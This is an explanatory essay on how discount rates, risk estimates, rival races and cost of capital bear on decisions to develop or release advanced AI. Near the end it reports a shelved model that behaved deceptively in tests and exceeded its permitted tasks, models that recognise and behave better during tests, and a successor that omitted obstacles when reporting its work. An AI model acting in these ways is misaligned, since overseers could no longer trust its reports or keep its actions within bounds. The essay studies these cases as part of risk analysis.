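| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | Doom | Cornucopia | AI without takeover | No transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 19% | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 20% | 11% | 70% | 0% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 15% | 65% | 20% | 0% |

People who give similar estimates of p(doom) can therefore expect very different benefits. A planner who is deciding whether to develop the technology should also set p₁ to 1, because the decision depends on what happens if the technology arrives. This doubles the risk in the first row to 38%.

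Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might refuse to develop the technology if the risk cannot be eliminated. The finding reverses only if wellbeing has no upper limit as consumption rises. In Jones's second model, 30% growth for ever would justify a risk of 6.3% if η is 2 and 2.3% if η is 3, but 67% if η is 1. All three rows of the table fail the test at the higher values of η and pass at the lowest.

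The discount rate matters more in this model when extinction comes late. If wellbeing is constant and everyone dies 50 years after the takeover, humanity loses 95% of its discounted future at a δ of 0.1%, but only 22% at 3%.

No one has asked experts for the four separate probabilities, so the numbers in the table are only examples. The planner in the model values consumption and the survival of humanity, but not longer individual lives. Counting longer lives as a benefit would raise the acceptable risk, as it does in Jones's model.

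### When faster growth lowers total risk

Refusing a technology may not be the safest choice if the world without it is already dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) consider a world where dangerous technologies already exist, so stagnation leaves people exposed to them indefinitely. Faster development can then lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, for two reasons. Society spends less time at each dangerous stage before it develops a solution. People also become richer, so spending on safety reduces their wellbeing less, and they would lose more in a catastrophe. Risk may therefore rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

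Suppose society needs 100 years of progress at the normal speed to make existing technologies safe. Until then, they carry a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year. Introducing new technologies adds another 0.05% a year at normal speed, and this added risk rises with the square of the speed because faster progress leaves less time for testing.

| Speed of development | Years until safety | Yearly hazard | Total chance of catastrophe |
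|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 200 | 0.21% | 35% |
| Normal | 100 | 0.25% | 22% |
| Double | 50 | 0.4% | 18% |
| Four times | 25 | 1% | 22% |
| Eight times | 12.5 | 3.4% | 35% |

In this hypothetical case, doubling the speed reduces total risk, but speeding up further raises it again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is usually above zero and may be high. Society can gain both consumption and safety by growing faster until it reaches that rate, after which it must trade one against the other.

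Total risk is undiscounted, so a catastrophe in 150 years counts the same as one next year. But moving faster brings danger forward, so people who discount the future may disagree about the best speed. Suppose wellbeing is constant and people value only survival. In this example, the more patient planner prefers to go faster. At a δ of 0.1%, double speed is worth 823 discounted years of life and normal speed 789. At 2%, normal speed is slightly better, at 45.0 years against 44.2.

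The argument fails if wealth doesn't lead to safety. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. *Summary: High risk, low reward* criticises an earlier version of the model for assuming that risk comes from consumption. If risk comes mainly from new technology, consuming less may not lower it. Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper warns that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy while research yields less and less.

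These objections are especially strong for advanced AI, because its main danger may come from deployment itself and because companies or countries in a race have little time for safety. The argument supports general economic growth, or faster work on defences, better than it supports hurrying the most dangerous system.

### Slow adoption while learning

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be harmful. Society can adopt it in some sectors before others, and learns about the harm over time. In the model, the best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, as evidence of its safety builds up.

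Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would have a 10% chance each year of causing a visible disaster. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to 8%, and after 20 years to 3%. Sectors where a failure would do little damage could adopt the technology at the start, while sectors where a failure could kill many people should wait.

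Some of the harm must be hard to undo, or society could adopt the technology everywhere and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. If the damage is also large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly.

Suppose that adopting a technology this year instead of next brings a gain of 1, but has a 1% chance of locking in a yearly loss that starts at 2 and grows with the technology at a rate g. If the discount rate is r, the expected present value of the loss is 0.02/(r − g).

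| Discount rate | Growth of the technology | Expected loss | Adopt this year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.67 | Yes |
| 5% | 4% | 2 | No |
| 3% | 2% | 2 | No |

The result depends on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, as the social cost of carbon does. The same gap appears in the online appendix's formula for how much potential damage is acceptable in a sector.

Firms will adopt advanced AI too quickly if other people bear part of the harm. A single rule for all sectors helps, but it usually can't produce the best outcome because the dangers differ between sectors. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that two economists favour combining a tax on machine learning with limits on its use in particular sectors.

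The economist Joshua Gans finds that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology in advance, since regulators know more by then. This approach suits harms such as fraud or faulty medical advice, but it doesn't help against extinction, after which nobody could sue or pay. Gradual adoption is similarly limited, because small trials can reveal dangers that cause small failures but not those that appear only when a system is powerful enough to take control.

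### Timing for people alive today

About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing, each year of delay would lead to many deaths that it could have prevented. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only effects on people who already exist.

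If people have 40 years left on average, but would have 1,400 if AI permanently made them as healthy as 20-year-olds, launching the AI raises life expectancy unless the chance of extinction is above 97%. Discounting lowers this cutoff, because most of the extra years are far away while the danger comes at launch. If people discount their own future at 3% a year and their yearly risk of death doesn't change with age, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 44%.

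That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If research makes AI safer over time, the better question is how long to wait. Let the risk at launch fall by a share k each year, and let m₀ and m₁ be people's yearly risk of death before and after launch. If they value every year of life equally apart from discounting at δ, someone who waits T years can expect

**[1 − e^(−(δ + m₀)T)] / (δ + m₀) + e^(−(δ + m₀)T)(1 − p₀e^(−kT)) / (δ + m₁)**

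discounted years of life, where p₀ is the risk today. This is highest if society launches when the risk has fallen to

**p\* = (m₀ − m₁) / (k + δ + m₀)**

The formula simplifies the problem, but it shows which factors change the launch date. The table assumes an initial risk of 30% that falls by about 10% a year. The last row considers extinction from other causes instead of individual deaths, with a risk of 0.1% a year before launch and 0.01% a year after.

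| Whose survival counts | δ | Launch when the risk is | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with 40 years left | 0% | 19% | 4.3 years |
| People with 40 years left | 3% | 16% | 6.5 years |
| People with 10 years left | 0% | 50% | None |
| All generations of humanity | 0% | 0.9% | 35 years |

Raising δ delays the launch by about two years. Bostrom finds that giving priority to the worst off brings the launch forward, because people who are old or seriously ill may not survive a long delay.

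The case for a short pause depends on how fast safety improves. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, people with 40 years left would do best to launch at once, because waiting would reduce the risk too little. If it fell by about half each year, a pause of a few years would cut the risk to around 5%. Safety work may go fastest just before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. Bostrom therefore favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

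### What Bostrom's calculation leaves out

Critics of the paper mainly attack the decision to count only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls it "abhorrent" to argue for faster AI development in present circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Bostrom's paper worries that people will cite the calculation to support acceleration even though it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replies that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible moral theory, so its implications are worth working out. In the introduction to the online version, he also says that he left an analysis aimed at minimising extinction risk for later work.

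Counting future generations changes the acceptable risk and the best wait more than any plausible change in δ does. In the table above, it lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to 0.9% and lengthens the wait from 4 years to 35. An individual who waits has a high chance of dying first, but humanity as a whole can wait for decades without much risk if other dangers are small. If those dangers are large and AI would remove them, the best wait is shorter, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument.

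Even people who care only about the living have reasons to be more cautious than maximising life expectancy would require. A gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of very long lives raises life expectancy, but few people would take it, just as few would bet their savings at slightly favourable odds. Many parents would also refuse a gamble that raised their own life expectancy if it endangered their children.

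Damon Binder finds a similar gap between private and shared interests in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. A risk of a few percent can be reasonable for humanity, but selfish people who value their own survival would accept a larger risk. The people who decide when to launch might therefore take too much risk even if they expected to face the same consequences as everyone else.

### Where the models disagree

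| Model | Main benefit of AI | Whose wellbeing counts | Effect of a higher discount rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, η = 1 | 10% growth | Present and future people | Lowers the acceptable risk | Accept up to about 33% |
| Jones, η = 2 or 3 | 10% growth | Present and future people | Raises the acceptable risk | Accept about 2% or less |
| Jones, death rate halved | Longer lives | Present and future people | Little, if AI is the only way to longer lives | Accept up to about 25% |
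| Growiec and Prettner | Growth of 20% to 30% | Humanity | Reduces the weight of late extinction | Pay heavily for safety; perhaps refuse if risk remains |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Wealth and better protection | Humanity | None on total risk, which is undiscounted | Keep growing, up to the safest rate |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Higher productivity | Society, which survives the harm | Favours faster adoption | Adopt gradually while learning |
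| Bostrom | Longer lives | People alive today | Lengthens the wait | Move quickly, then pause briefly |

In Jones's model, η accounts for the fall from 33% to 2%. The most important difference between the authors' assumptions is whether future generations count. Refusing AI may mean that someone alive today dies within decades of something it could have cured, but for humanity it may only delay the cure, a small loss compared with extinction. A high social discount rate has nearly the same effect as leaving future generations out. At 3% a year, with a constant number of births, people born more than a century from now together receive only 5% of the total weight given to future people.

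## Testing an AI deployment decision across discount rates

The models in the last section produce recommendations about advanced AI in general. A government or company with one particular system must decide whether another year of safety work is worth the delay. An invented example shows how much that decision depends on the discount rate.

### Deploying now or waiting a year

Suppose a new AI system is ready to launch. If the launch goes well, it permanently raises everyone's wellbeing by a share b. With probability p it kills everyone at once, and wellbeing is zero from then on. Waiting a year lowers p by an amount Δ. Each year of delay multiplies the value of wellbeing by 1 − δ, where δ covers time preference and dangers unrelated to this system. (The system's own danger is already in p, so including it in δ would count it twice.)

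If one year at today's level of wellbeing counts as 1, an endless series of such years is worth 1/δ, and life after a successful launch is worth (1 + b)/δ. The two options are therefore worth:

- **Deploy now:** (1 − p)(1 + b)/δ
- **Wait a year:** 1 + (1 − δ)(1 − p + Δ)(1 + b)/δ

The 1 in the second line is the year of ordinary life that people have while they wait. Setting the two values equal and multiplying both by δ/(1 + b) gives

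δ/(1 + b) + (1 − δ)(1 − p + Δ) = 1 − p

and solving for Δ gives the cut in risk at which waiting breaks even:

**Δ = δ[(1 − p) − 1/(1 + b)] / (1 − δ)**

The table shows this break-even cut, in percentage points, when p is 5%.

| Gain in wellbeing (b) | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0.045 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 0.095 | 0.96 | 2.9 |

If the system would double wellbeing (b = 1), a year's work that cuts the risk by more than 1.4 points justifies waiting at every δ from 0.1% to 3%. A cut of less than 0.045 points justifies it at none of them. For anything in between, the verdict changes at

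**δ = Δ / [Δ + (1 − p) − 1/(1 + b)]**

which is about 0.2% for a cut of 0.1 points, 1.1% for 0.5 points and 2.2% for 1 point. Planners who use a lower δ than this should wait, and those who use a higher one should launch.

The bottom row is useful to people who can't agree on how good AI would be. Waiting only postpones the benefit by a year, so cutting the risk by 3 percentage points is worth a year's delay at every δ up to 3%, however large the benefit. If the system would raise wellbeing by less than about 5.3%, nobody should launch it with a 5% risk of extinction, whatever the discount rate.

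A planner who waits must make the same decision again a year later. If the risk starts at 5% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, the best wait is 22 years at a δ of 0.1%, one year at 1% and none at 3%. A higher δ shortens the wait here but lengthened it in the last section's example based on longer lives. Bostrom finds that impatience favours delay when AI would only add distant years to people's lives, but favours an early launch when AI would also make life much better straight away.

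### When the harm would happen

The system in the example kills everyone on launch day, but some dangers would take longer. Criminals might misuse a system within months, while a society that gradually handed its decisions to AI might lose control only after decades. The next table shows how much more weight a loss gets when an analyst lowers the discount rate to 1%.

| Years until the loss | Lowering the rate from 3% to 1% | Lowering the rate from 7% to 1% |
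|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 30 | 1.8 times | 5.6 times |
| 50 | 2.7 times | 18 times |
| 100 | 7.1 times | 320 times |

For a disaster expected within ten years, misjudging the probability by a factor of two matters more than switching from the lowest commonly used discount rate to the highest.

A late harm also changes the value of waiting. If the catastrophe would strike T years after launch, whenever the launch takes place, the break-even cut becomes

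**Δ = δ[1 − p(1 − δ)^T − 1/(1 + b)] / (1 − δ)^(T + 1)**

With p at 5% and b at 1, the results in percentage points are:

| Harm after launch | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.045 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| After 10 years | 0.046 | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| After 50 years | 0.048 | 0.78 | 6.9 |
| After 100 years | 0.050 | 1.3 | 32 |

The last two figures at 3% are larger than the whole 5% risk, so a planner with that δ would launch immediately even if one more year of work would make the system perfectly safe. At 0.1%, the date makes almost no difference.

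The second table assumes that nobody could reduce the danger after launch. If people could notice and reverse a slow loss of control, the true p would be lower for late harms, and that would be a better reason to launch than the discount rate.

### Fast growth in the Ramsey rule

The example discounts wellbeing directly. An analyst who discounts money instead would normally take the rate from the Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, but AI can make this rule very misleading. With δ at 0.1% and η at 2, growth of 10% a year gives a discount rate of 20.1%. Growth of 30%, at the top of the range that Growiec and Prettner consider, gives a rate of 60.1%.

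These rates are correct for extra consumption during a boom, but not for outcomes in which the growth ends or never happens. The table gives the present value of one extra dollar in 20 years, depending on how the economy develops.

| Outcome over 20 years | Yearly growth | Ramsey rate | Present value of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI boom | 10% | 20.1% | $0.02 |
| Ordinary growth | 2% | 4.1% | $0.44 |
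| No growth | 0% | 0.1% | $0.98 |
| Collapse that halves consumption | −3.5% | −6.8% | $3.92 |

Suppose the boom has a 95% chance and the collapse a 5% chance. A sure dollar is then worth about 21 cents today. This implies a discount rate of 7.7%, well below the boom's 20.1%, even though the boom is 19 times as likely. A food reserve that would provide $1 trillion of help, but only after the collapse, has an expected present value of $196 billion. If its expected benefit were discounted at the boom's rate, the reserve would appear to be worth less than $1 billion.

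The error is about as large for deaths. At a VSL of $10 million, a 5% chance that 8 billion people die in 20 years is an expected loss of $4,000 trillion. Discounted at 20.1%, the loss falls to $72 trillion, and a technology with benefits of $500 trillion would easily pass a cost-benefit test. But the VSL rises about 55-fold during the boom, and including that rise brings the loss back to about $3,900 trillion. The loss is also about $3,900 trillion if there is no growth, because the discount rate is then only 0.1%.

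AI could also change δ, the discount rate on wellbeing. Growiec and Prettner use values from 0.2% to 5%, but note that δ might fall towards zero if medical progress greatly lengthened people's lives. In that case, a successful AI would lower δ while raising the discount rate on money.

### Deaths, other dangers and testing

The example leaves out several things that could change the break-even cut. The next table changes the basic case in one way at a time, keeping p at 5% and b at 1. Figures are in percentage points.

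| What the calculation adds | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.045 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| Other extinction risks of 0.1% a year, which AI would remove | 0.14 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| Deaths during the delay, if only people alive today count | 0.76 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| A 50% chance that a rival launches first with a system one point riskier | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The second row reflects the danger of waiting, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner also stress. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total risk when the risk from AI is high compared with other risks. McAleese adds that waiting could make AI more dangerous, for instance through a war or a build-up of computing power that later allows very sudden progress. If so, Δ would be negative, and waiting would fail at every discount rate.

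Deaths during the delay have a much larger effect if only people alive today count. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the population. If AI would prevent nearly all of these deaths, each year of waiting does about as much harm as an extra 0.7-percentage-point risk of extinction. With later generations counted fully, a δ of 0.1% and 40 years of life lost per death, the deaths raise the break-even cut in risk only from 0.045 to about 0.07 percentage points.

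Waiting can also be worthwhile even if it only gives people information. Suppose the 5% risk means that one system in 20 would certainly kill everyone and the other 19 are safe. A year of testing that identified the dangerous system would be worth the delay at any δ below 5.3%. This holds even if the developers could not repair the system, because they could decide not to launch it. If the tests caught only half of the dangerous systems, the limit would be 2.7%.

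Real tests may well be less informative than that. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Systems can also behave better when they recognise a test than they would in use. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. If that trend continues, a year of testing will reveal less about the risk.

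### How much safety a delay would buy

The analysis so far takes Δ as given, but nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model around this unknown. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, below a ceiling. The regulator also promises to delay development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival can't overtake.

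The model covers the period from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months. Without protection, the final system would exceed the ceiling about 57-fold, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If a laboratory used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task about 17. The regulator allows 30 months in total, so safety research must be at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes for any policy to meet both the ceiling and the time limit.

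One policy in the model is to do only safety research at first and then follow the original development path. Because computing power quadruples every year, a laboratory that starts development a year late can match the original pace of research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can use the rest for safety or customers. At the lowest productivity for which the policy works, it reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version with the smallest loss to customers needs 7.5 months of safety work at the start, and they lose 4.1% of that value.

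Gan doesn't convert risk into the same units as services, but the one-year example gives a rough result. If AI would double wellbeing, launching with a 75% risk is worse than never launching, whatever the discount rate, while launching with an 8% risk is much better than never launching. In this scenario, people with very different values of δ should all favour the delay. The figures come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from data, so they don't establish how large Δ is for any real system.

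### Rivals who do not wait

A laboratory that waits may only be letting a rival launch first. If the rival would launch an equally risky system on the same day, waiting would neither help nor harm society, and the break-even cut in the example would stay the same. The cut rises only if the rival's system is more dangerous, as in the last row of the table above.

For the competitors themselves, however, losing the race can be very costly. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models two countries racing to deploy advanced AI. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of the investment, π the chance that the system is safe and D the damage to each country if it isn't. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

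- **Leader:** πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Follower:** −(1 − π)D

The expected damage appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. A country prefers to lead whenever V is above I/π, but leading has a positive net present value only when V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/π. Suppose the investment is $1 trillion, the damage would be $1,000 trillion and the system has a 95% chance of being safe. Both countries will race for any prize worth more than about $1.05 trillion, but leading has a negative net present value unless the prize is worth at least about $54 trillion.

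Tan concludes that even a serious accident might not slow the race, because both countries would expect more damage but the advantage of going first would stay the same. A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has another reason to hurry. If it believes its system is one percentage point safer, avoiding the rival's system is worth $10 trillion to it in this example, ten times the cost of the investment.

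These conditions don't include a discount rate, so lowering the rate would not stop the race. Sharing the prize could stop it, because a country that receives half either way gains nothing by going first. Tan also suggests making the winner liable for damage. But with these payoffs, making a winner-takes-all race safe would require liability equal to the full $1,000 trillion, which nobody could pay.

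The model assumes a country that waits can't affect the danger. This assumption is too pessimistic if the leader is well ahead and can use the time for safety work. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower starts six months behind and needs about 12 months to catch up once the leader pauses. The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe for different lengths of time that the development period would last at full speed.

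| Policy | 18-month development | 36-month development |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses alone, for about 12 months | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

In the faster case, extending a joint pause from 24 to 36 months lowers the risk by 4.4 percentage points. By the one-year formula, with b at 1, that reduction would justify the extra year at any δ below about 9%. The main obstacle in this model is therefore getting both sides to comply, and agreeing on a discount rate would help very little.

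### A company's cost of capital

Companies discount profits at their cost of capital, the return that their investors demand, which is usually well above a social discount rate. Suppose a company would earn profits with a present value of V if its system proved safe and nothing otherwise. Launching now is worth (1 − p)V. If a year's delay pushes back all the profits and the cost of capital is c, waiting is worth (1 − p + Δ)V/(1 + c). The break-even cut in risk is therefore

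**Δ = c(1 − p)**

With a 5% risk, this is 1.9 percentage points at a cost of capital of 2%, 6.5 points at the 6.89% that shares have historically returned, and 14 points at 15%. A company whose cost of capital is above about 5.3% would not wait a year even to remove the whole risk. It loses only its own profits in a catastrophe, so it has no financial reason to count everyone else's losses. (Its managers would also die, which may matter more to them than the calculation does.)

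Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If all its profits came a year late, a company of that value would lose about $82 billion at a 7% discount rate and about $25 billion at 2%. Delaying a single model would cost much less, unless a competitor permanently took the company's customers.

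A discount rate that suits a choice between two data centres is wrong for deciding how much danger to impose on the public. A regulator who relied on a developer's own investment appraisal would be using the same rate for both decisions.

### How companies made release decisions in 2026

Companies have described their release decisions mainly in terms of thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means it can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

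That rating led to stronger safeguards rather than a ban on release. OpenAI has also limited who can use its most dangerous tools, releasing GPT-6 Cyber in November only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said it had already helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, so that maintainers could fix the flaws before attackers used them.

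In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was "a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains part of the trade-off. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but a more persistent model may also carry on when it should stop and ask.

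OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, two to seven weeks after the shelved model would have appeared. Customers had a close substitute in the meantime, because OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and described it as nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price. A seven-week delay reduces the present value of a benefit by 0.9% at a 7% discount rate and by 0.1% at 1%. The decision therefore depended on how much harm the shelved model might have done and how much better its successor would be, and no plausible discount rate could have settled it.

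Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay improved safety. According to the passages thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also rated it "High" for AI self-improvement, a level none of its earlier public models had reached. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether OpenAI fixed the problems that had stopped GPT-6.1.

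### Thresholds and cost-benefit tests

A threshold has practical advantages over a cost-benefit test. Testers can check whether a model breaks into a protected system or misreports its own actions, but they can't observe a 2% chance of extinction. A threshold also doesn't require them to agree on a discount rate or the value of a life. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's "adequate protection" standard works similarly.

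Setting the threshold still involves the same trade-off, but less visibly. Gan cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project to cap the existential risk from each leading company at, for example, 1% a month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would create a risk of about 11%. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 1% chance of it would be an expected loss of $800 trillion at a VSL of $10 million, or $80 trillion at a VSL of $1 million. World output is about $10 trillion a month, and a month of faster progress would have to be worth many times that to justify the risk. This threshold could therefore allow far more danger than a cost-benefit test would.

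A threshold can also be too strict, since it usually leaves out the benefits of release. It doesn't show how long a developer should wait once a model has failed, or whether another month of work is worth more than the month of benefits lost by waiting. The developer can use the break-even formula to answer those questions, provided that someone can estimate Δ.

Economists have begun to publish discounted models of release decisions. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can give selected defenders access for a limited time before releasing the model to everyone. The study adds up the discounted benefits before and after general release, then subtracts the costs of delay and the expected harm in each period.

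A simple version of the benefit calculation suggests that the discount rate has little effect on the benefits lost by giving defenders a short head start. If restricted access provides 60% of the benefits of general release, a six-month head start loses about a fifth of one year's benefits at either 1% or 7%. The rate would matter more for harms that continue or grow long after release.

OpenAI discusses risks and benefits in separate documents. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) organises the assessment by categories of dangerous capability and the safeguards for each, while its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the benefits to customers. Jain's stated reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 concerned the model's behaviour and included no estimate of net present value. It is unclear whether any developer or regulator has published a discounted cost-benefit case for releasing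 a particular AI model. Such a case would need to state at least p, Δ, the expected date of harm and whose losses count. Outsiders could then check whether the decision changes at another discount rate.
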